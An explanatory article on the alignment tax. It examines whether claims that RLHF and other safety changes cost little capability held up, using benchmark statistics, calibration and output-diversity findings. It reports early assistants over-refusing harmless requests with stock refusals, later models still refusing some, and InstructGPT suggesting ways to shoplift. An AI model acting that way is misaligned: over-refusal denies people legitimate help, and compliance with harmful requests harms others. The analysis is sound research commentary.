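# How Well Past Claims of Cheap Safety Modifications Held Up at Scale

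## What it means for a safety change to be cheap

An AI developer that makes a language model safer usually gives something up. The safer model may score lower on tests, refuse harmless questions, cost more to run or be released months later. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax (some papers say "safety tax"). Developers have often reported that a particular safety change carries almost no tax. These reports matter because, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes, safety techniques are more likely to be used when they are simple to implement and leave general capability intact. But each report covers particular models and tests, and the change then goes into larger models that the public uses for things nobody tested.

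### Where a safety change enters

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods, which developers combine in various ways. They can fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers. They can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people would probably prefer. They can also use direct preference optimization, which learns from similar preference data without a separate reward model.

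A developer can make a safety change at any point along this line. It can alter the pretraining data by removing dangerous text or, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, by adding synthetic text. It can design the network differently. It can teach the model in post-training to refuse certain requests. Or it can leave the model alone and build a system around it, such as a classifier that checks each request and answer. Where the change is made partly determines its drawbacks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that outside guards always add delay and complexity, while training a model on safety data often reduces its general ability.

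### The alignment tax as a number

The simplest way to measure the tax is to subtract one test score from another:

alignment tax = score without the safety change − score with the safety change

A positive result means that the model got worse at the test, and a negative one means that it got better. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports both. The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A dial set how strongly they were aligned towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Here are the scores with the dial at 0 and at 2.

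| Test | Llama at 0 | Llama at 2 | Tax | Qwen at 0 | Qwen at 2 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.78 | 60.01 | −0.23 | 71.39 | 69.31 | 2.08 |
| CMMLU (the same in Chinese) | 47.56 | 48.04 | −0.48 | 81.84 | 80.49 | 1.35 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.01 | 54.74 | 2.27 | 82.22 | 65.50 | 16.72 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 54.29 | 61.07 | −6.78 | 56.37 | 61.05 | −4.68 |

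Llama's average over the four tests rises by 1.3 points, which hides its loss in mathematics. Qwen loses nearly 17 points in mathematics, but the paper's summary states that reasoning ability "decreases slightly". Anyone who read only that summary or Llama's average would call the change cheap.

Researchers disagree about whether a negative tax, meaning a gain in performance, should count as a tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before they answer, treats equal or better performance as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, which assumes a result that ought to be measured.

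The formula also ignores how much safer the change makes the model, so a change that does nothing would have a tax of zero. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety, or as the amount of training compute equivalent to that loss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found a real example of this problem in the model Qwen3, whose safety training seemed to have little downside for users in several languages other than English because its safety behaviour mostly failed to engage in those languages.

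### From a worry about time to a set of prices

Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2017 piece on the development time that alignment would add is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry. According to the EA Forum, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: persuade or organise people to bear it, or reduce it. Claims that a safety change is cheap belong to the second approach. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to measure "alignment taxes/bonuses" on language models, and the term became common with InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained with human feedback.

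In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. At OpenAI, this took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by the time Leike wrote. Leike also thought that most of the development tax did not depend on model size, so it should shrink as a share of the total as models grow, but this reasoning does not apply to a performance tax.

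Leike prefers to measure a performance tax in extra computing rather than lost points. If the aligned model matches the original only when it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, which counts all four attempts; counting only the three extra ones, as in the first case, gives 30%. Measuring the tax this way converts a test score into money. Leike guessed that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways too. For an AI system that does alignment research and has no customers to lose, Leike thought a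 tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

### Costs that a claim can leave out

Leike's performance tax covers a lot of ground, and a developer who reports "no loss of capability" has usually looked at only part of it. The costs worth separating are these:

- Lower scores on standard benchmarks, the usual measure.
- Over-refusal, meaning that the model declines harmless requests. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at catching this because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, their questions rarely set off a model's safety behaviour.
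- Thinner answers. On two of the three test sets that Yoon and colleagues used, models with and without their safety behaviour refused at nearly the same rate, yet a judge model still found the safer answers less helpful, mostly because they gave fewer usable details and covered less.
- Lower output diversity (the model gives much the same answer each time) and worse calibration (its stated confidence no longer matches how often it is right). *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects earlier findings of both after post-training.
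- Loss of access to a whole subject. A model that will not discuss virology costs most users nothing and a virologist nearly everything, and an average over all users hardly registers it.
- Computing, either once in training or again on every request.
- Delay, whether before release or while the user waits for an answer.

### What "no significant drop" can hide

Even for benchmark scores, the most common form of the claim is weaker than it sounds. A test has a finite number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. A real loss can hide inside that noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect when both models answer the same questions:

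smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × σ / √n

Here n is the number of questions, and σ measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across questions. The 2.8 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Because the formula uses the square root of n, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

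In a plausible example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), with σ at one third, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Many tests are much smaller. With 198 questions and one answer to each, the smallest detectable gap in Miller's example is 13.2 points, or 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that, in a simple comparison of two overall HumanEval scores near 50%, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. So a model could fall from 50% to 40% after safety training and its developer could truthfully report no significant drop. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

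Large tests help, but even with MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to resolve to this standard. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts and a new version that halves the rate. A test of 250 prompts has a 14.9% chance of detecting the improvement, and a reliable test would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The same calculation applies to a safety change that makes a model refuse one more harmless request in every 200.

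*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer who wants to show that a change is cheap needs to report the largest loss that the data still allow, because "no significant drop" leaves the size of that possible loss unstated.

### Can safety pay for itself?

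Some researchers think the term "alignment tax" is misleading. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay of September 2024, argues that the best alignment techniques make models more capable, so companies will adopt them for commercial reasons even if they don't care about safety. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its base model, and the leading laboratories all adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which reported that alignment training improved large models but made those below about 10 billion parameters perform worse.

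The first reader to comment on the essay objected that the tax cannot be less than zero. The reader doubted that a model would be less capable if RLHF raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, and suspected that it would be more capable, since users already complain about refusals. A system that considers both the ethics of an action and its chances of success will also take slightly longer than one that considers only its chances of success. The essayists replied that RLHF does far more to distinguish GPT-4 from its base model than add a few refusals, and that its gains are integral to how the technique works.

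This is mostly a disagreement about the baseline. RLHF easily beats a base model, which hardly follows instructions. The right comparison for a safety claim is a model with the same training aimed only at helpfulness, and neither side offered that measurement. Leike also thought the tax on usability was strongly negative for most purposes, but admitted that customers' preference for aligned models did not account for refusals and content restrictions. The objection about running costs is right for guards and extra deliberation, which make every request more expensive, but weaker for RLHF itself, since further training does not change the cost of producing a token. A company can still adopt the whole package, since it cares about the net effect. A safety measure that makes a model less useful or more expensive to run can therefore spread because it comes with something customers want.

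### Evidence, and who can produce it

Settling such arguments requires a paired comparison, a test of two models or systems that differ only in the safety change. Without one, a lower score might come from differences in training data, training settings or test format.

Askell and colleagues tested an easy case, a safety change that was only a prompt. It consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, placed before the user's text. They ran the same models with and without it. On programming problems, the prompt hurt the small models' performance and improved that of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every model size, but question formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did. They cautioned that heavier interventions might still hurt performance.

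When a safety change is made through training, measuring its effect requires two models, one trained with the change and one without. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions. One copy got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. On harmless English questions that sound dangerous, a judge model preferred the answers of the copy without safety data 57.9% of the time.

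Outsiders can do this with a small open model and their own safety recipe, but rarely with the models that people actually use. Training a large model twice is prohibitively expensive, developers do not publish their safety data, and many commercial models have closed weights. For their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues had to use released models that had lost their refusal behaviour as stand-ins. The developer who claims that a change is cheap is therefore often the only one who can check the claim properly.

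Outsiders have to work from the public record. For each safety change, they can ask what the developer claimed, how large the models were, what was measured, whether developers went on to adopt the change, and what they or anyone else found later. Model size needs particular scrutiny because, as Canale notes, most published comparisons across scale cover between two and five model sizes, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. Adoption is useful but ambiguous evidence, since a law or a scandal may force a company to keep a safeguard that isn't cheap. Later findings are harder to interpret because they usually concern a newer model in which the developer has also changed many other things.

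## Human-feedback training and benchmark scores

RLHF is the best-known safety change that developers have said causes little loss in performance. That loss is hard to measure because the same training also teaches the model to follow instructions, which raises its scores on many tests. A large gain from instruction following can easily mask a modest loss from the safety training.

### How RLHF works

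OpenAI used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process, which relied on about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts that came from customers or from the contractors themselves, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores translate into predictions about people:

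probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

Reinforcement learning came last. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight times each, and the reward model scored every answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model in small steps to raise the average value of this quantity:

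r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model only imitates human judgement and a model that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training has made every token of a 200-token answer about 28% more likely, the logarithm is about 50, and the answer loses about one point of reward.

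The penalty measures drift only on answers to the training prompts, so nothing in the formula directly protects abilities that those prompts rarely require.

### InstructGPT's losses and the repair

InstructGPT did lose some of these abilities. Its scores fell on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP (DROP often requires arithmetic too), on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and worried that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax.

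Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds another term to the quantity that training maximises:

\+ γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The term rises when the model predicts the passage well, so training continues to reward predicting text while the model learns to write answers that score well. For each small batch, the program computes one update from the scored answers and another from the original text, then applies their sum. Each batch has eight passages for every answer. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 at every model size.

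Ouyang and colleagues tried a heavier drift penalty on their smallest model. The losses remained even with β at 100 times its usual value, and the reward dropped considerably. This fits the blind spot described above.

The following table gives the alignment tax in points, calculated from their scores for GPT-3 and the two kinds of RLHF model. The prompts contained no worked examples (zero-shot testing).

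| Test | Plain RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | Plain RLHF, 175 billion | PPO-ptx, 1.3 billion | PPO-ptx, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6.60 | 20.62 | 6.51 | 4.45 |
| DROP | 2.98 | 14.45 | 2.97 | 12.30 |
| French to English | 10.80 | 14.76 | 4.88 | 4.64 |
| HellaSwag | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.3 | −2.6 |

At 175 billion parameters, mixing in pretraining text removed most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and turned the HellaSwag loss into a gain, but it helped little on DROP. Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the DROP loss, since a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations scored 15.79, against 27.53 for GPT-3.

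When the prompt includes a few worked examples (few-shot testing), the large PPO-ptx model's loss falls to 1.93 points on DROP and 3.17 in translation, and disappears on SQuAD. Part of the zero-shot loss is therefore probably due to format. The two reading tests compare the model's words with a short reference answer, so an assistant that replies in a full sentence loses marks even when it is right. Format can't explain everything, though, because the large model trained with plain RLHF still lost 17.8 points on SQuAD when given worked examples.

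Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their results were good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique". This is fair for the repaired model when it is given worked examples, but too favorable when it is not. They used SQuAD and DROP to judge how much old text to mix in, so those two tests are not an independent check of the repair.

The repair doubled the time that reinforcement learning took. But the whole run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

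OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Public tests captured little of this improvement because they mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. For most of these customers, the better answers outweighed the loss of a few points on DROP.

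### "Essentially no cost"

Anthropic's first experiment, by Askell and colleagues, was the prompt of sample conversations described earlier, which lowered the coding scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The prompt ran to 4,600 words, which is a lot to put before every request, so they also developed context distillation, which fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it made with it. The distilled models' scores on Lambada fell slightly, by about as much as the prompted models' scores did. People chatting with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

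In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started RLHF from these distilled models. They trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and reported many benefits and "essentially no cost to performance". Their answer to whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities was "an almost-categorical no".

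Bai and colleagues' main evidence was an average score over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. Small models scored worse after the training, a loss the paper called a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. These large models improved on every individual test except TriviaQA.

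If a few worked examples are enough for the base model to catch up with the RLHF model, then RLHF has mostly made existing knowledge easier to access, which helps people who don't want to write examples but doesn't improve the model's underlying ability. The coding results support this interpretation. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, and the 52-billion-parameter model improved on HumanEval whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. They described the improvement as modest, and found that a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model.

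The severe taxes on small models are also less clear than they look. Nearly all the human feedback concerned answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgements about text quite unlike their own. The test format also contributed, because Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in the multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They warned that the resulting sudden jump in scores with model size was arguably misleading.

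It is harder to explain why RLHF raised benchmark scores at Anthropic when it had lowered them at OpenAI before OpenAI's fix. The choice of tests explains part of the difference, since Anthropic's average left out translation and the two reading tests on which OpenAI's scores had fallen. But both companies used HellaSwag, where plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model by 3.8 points and Anthropic's large models improved. Anthropic's penalty for drifting from the starting model was only a twentieth of OpenAI's, so gentler training does not explain its better results. The two companies also used different starting models, feedback and reward model sizes. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all its models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues found that small reward models are easier to exploit. That might account for some of OpenAI's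 loss, but nobody ran an experiment to isolate the effect of reward model size.

### Helpfulness gained, harmlessness paid for

The two companies were also measuring different things. InstructGPT was not trained to refuse requests. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the finished model complied with most harmful instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered suggestions such as switching bar codes. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, no less without that prompt, and much more when prompted to be offensive. OpenAI's finding of only a small loss in benchmark scores therefore applies to training a model to follow instructions. This training made the model more truthful, but it was very different from teaching the restrictions that people now associate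 with safety training.

Bai and colleagues trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and collected feedback for each separately. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training. The two goals conflicted sharply. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous question is often the most harmful.

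The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This is their best evidence that training for harmlessness reduces helpfulness less in larger models, although they measured the effect in the models that grade answers, not the assistants that write them.

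At an earlier stage of the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to their data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and earns a nearly perfect score for harmlessness. And because the crowdworkers always picked the worse answer, the models couldn't learn from the data what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, but later models still refused some harmless requests.

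The headline test results from Bai and colleagues don't show whether harmlessness training lowered scores, because they compare base models with models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If helpfulness training added four points and harmlessness training took one away, the comparison would show a three-point gain and hide the loss. Bai and colleagues could have separated the two effects, since they had also trained some models for helpfulness alone. They used those models to show that a purely helpful model is far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues, in which safety examples made a model's answers less helpful, comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training, although it used ordinary fine-tuning instead of RLHF.

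### What later comparisons found

The best-known support for the early claim that human-feedback training does not reduce performance came from GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams to the base model and to the version with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Unlike InstructGPT's training, GPT-4's included refusing dangerous requests, so this result reflects the combined effect of refusal training and the rest of RLHF. It is still a net figure for one kind of test, and multiple-choice exams would miss much of InstructGPT's decline, which was largest on reading and translation tests that required the model to write its answer.

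Smaller open models fared worse. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They mainly used a simpler method than PPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the one the reward model scores highest. They measured losses against a model that could already follow instructions, so gains from learning to follow instructions were less likely to mask those losses. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense question answering rose for a while and then fell. The losses therefore depended on how far they pushed the training, which a single before-and-after comparison would not show.

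Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, including stopping early and penalising changes to the model's parameters. Nearly all of them bought back test scores by giving up reward. The best trade came from averaging the model's parameters before and after RLHF:

averaged model = (1 − α) × parameters before RLHF + α × parameters after RLHF

This needs no further training, and α can be adjusted afterwards. It did better than mixing in old text, the method behind PPO-ptx, on two of three groups of tests, even when Lin and colleagues used four times as much old text as RLHF data. They suggest this was because the old text covered only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. A refined version, with different values of α for different layers, raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a public model with 7 billion parameters, from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to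 37.23. It also raised the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tax remained.

An unchanged average can also conceal a lot of movement underneath. If a model goes from 70% to 75%, it may have learned the answers to 5% of the questions and forgotten nothing, or learned 15% and forgotten 10%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, counting answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. They also subtracted the changes to expect from lucky guesses. For questions with k options, the expected share that goes from right to wrong by luck alone is:

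(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and the accuracies above, this comes to 2.5% of the questions.

The researchers tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Turning a base model into an instruction-following one caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantially improved performance in mathematics. Earlier laboratory studies had led them to expect far more forgetting. They caution that a wrong answer may only mean that the knowledge has become harder to draw out. Some of the changes may also be noise, because they sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently the second time. Averaging parameters, which had worked well for Lin and colleagues, did not reliably reduce forgetting here.

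These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, and the effect of its safety component has become harder to isolate because developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that reports often overstate the gains from this training. Some give the trained model many attempts at each problem and the base model only a few, and the gap shrinks when both get the same number. Others use scores that rise when a model attempts more questions. On one set of factual questions, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained to reason left 63. On the questions both attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at 17.4% and 17.1%. Anyone who uses inflated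 gains like these to show that post-training as a whole does not reduce performance will also underestimate how much its safety component reduces it.

The choice of tests also limits the evidence. *CapTrack* (2026) tabulates 13 earlier studies of what models forget in later training, and finds that the studies focused on knowledge stored in the model's parameters and much less on changes in how a model behaves and carries out tasks. A model can lose output diversity and calibration, for instance, without any change in its knowledge score.

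### Did larger models pay less?

Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A weak version of the trend they reported with model size has held up. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less after instruction training, but they called this reduction in forgetting marginal in models that had further pretraining on a specialist subject such as programming.

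The stronger version of the claim, that alignment training lowers small models' scores and raises large models' scores, looks doubtful. OpenAI's own figures contradict it for plain RLHF, which lowered SQuAD scores three times as much in the largest model as in the smallest. GPT-4 was much more capable than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but RLHF raised its exam score by only 0.3 points, which is parity rather than a growing gain.

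The training recipe and the model family seem to matter at least as much as size. In the experiment with adjustable alignment, Llama 3.1 gained on average, while Qwen2.5, at nearly the same size, lost 3.9 points. Within OpenAI's model family, adding text from the 175-billion-parameter model's original training to its human-feedback training changed its SQuAD score by 16 points.

### Adoption

Every major developer now trains its assistants with human feedback or a closely related method. Lin and colleagues observed that nearly all the latest open models on a popular leaderboard used either the best-answer method described above or direct preference optimization. Ouyang and colleagues proposed adoption as a test, since developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and RLHF passed it easily.

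Developers adopted human-feedback training that taught models to be both helpful and harmless, and they would have adopted the helpfulness training for commercial reasons alone. InstructGPT shows this clearly, because customers found it a much better product even though it would also help them shoplift. Companies have other reasons to keep the harmlessness training, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, and those reasons would apply even if it lowered scores by several points on every test.

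## Human-feedback training, variety and calibration

The benchmarks behind the early claims about RLHF mostly score one answer per question as right or wrong. OpenAI's public tests of InstructGPT and Anthropic's seven-test average would therefore not have detected a loss of calibration or output diversity. Anthropic's programming test came closest to an exception, because it allowed a hundred attempts per problem and varied attempts help. The largest model's score on that test improved.

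### Calibration before and after

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can read off how confident it is in each option of a multiple-choice question. If the model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share that are right|

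Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a 90% probability of being right, and 45 of them (75%) are. It gives the other 40 a 60% probability, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The second group is perfectly calibrated and the first is off by 15 points, so the calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. An accuracy benchmark can't detect this error, because the model's accuracy is 69% and would still be 69% if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

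OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known comparison of one model before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, post-training raised the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Post-training barely changed the model's average exam score.

Smaller open models show the problem too, and it seems to be partly repairable. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion) that developers had trained with direct preference optimization had the worst calibration of the versions compared. Two kinds of further fine-tuning improved it, as did temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

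Differences in calibration between generations of models can be larger than the loss from post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two models rather than one model before and after post-training, but it may help explain why few customers complained.

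Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, like training for human approval, harms calibration. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of doubt gets none.

### Why rewarding preferred answers narrows them

RLHF raises the reward of the model's answers, minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reached the best possible value of that quantity, each answer would end up with this probability:

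new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all answers)

Take a model that has four metaphors for time. People like "river" slightly more than "thief", and "thief" slightly more than the other two.

| Metaphor | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.2 | 40% | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Thief | 0.1 | 30% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
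| Weaver | 0 | 20% | 4.9% | 0.002% |
| Glacier | 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| Effective number of answers | | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.03 |

The last row gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as hard to predict (e raised to the entropy of the distribution). With these rewards, people would choose "river" over "weaver" only 55% of the time. But at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that mild preference nearly eliminates "weaver". The formula scores each answer separately, so it doesn't reward a model for giving a different answer on the next attempt.

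Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the table shows the direction of the pressure but not its size. The same pressure can worsen calibration. If option A is right 60% of the time, a model rewarded for right answers earns the most reward by always choosing A, so its probability for A moves towards 100%.

### Measured losses of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the cleanest early test of RLHF itself in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those of the version without RLHF. On a third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply one another, the two versions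 did not differ meaningfully. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike.

In exchange for less variety, RLHF produced better summaries, including of news articles unlike anything in the training data. In a separate experiment, RLHF models also coped much better with unfamiliar multi-step instructions. Under the formula for the optimum, a higher β preserves variety, as the table above shows. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, both quality and variety fell, so the formula is an incomplete guide to real training runs.

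Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied the effective-number calculation to each step of text generation. They compared base and assistant versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, drawing 50 answers to each prompt. Post-training cut the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. Because so few tokens are plausible, users who turn up the randomness setting often see little change.

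Some tasks require unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistant versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, though they slightly favoured 7. The assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread, and Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. When the assistants wrote ten numbers in a row, their lists most often had no repeats, whereas a truly random list most often has three.

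West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek, against a program that could read their probabilities. Here are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
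| Tulu assistant, instruction fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu assistant, with preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu assistant, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

These scores exaggerate the practical harm, because an ordinary opponent can't see a player's probabilities. They still show how exploitable the assistants became, and that much of the damage in hide and seek came from instruction fine-tuning, before any preference training.

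In the smaller poetry contest, people compared four-line poems by the base model and two assistants on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Overall, people preferred an assistant's poem on three of the four topics. Across the poems, the correlation of preference was 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four topics are too few to settle much about creativity, but if these tastes are typical, training on preferences will push models towards pleasant poems.

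### Do all assistants give the same answer?

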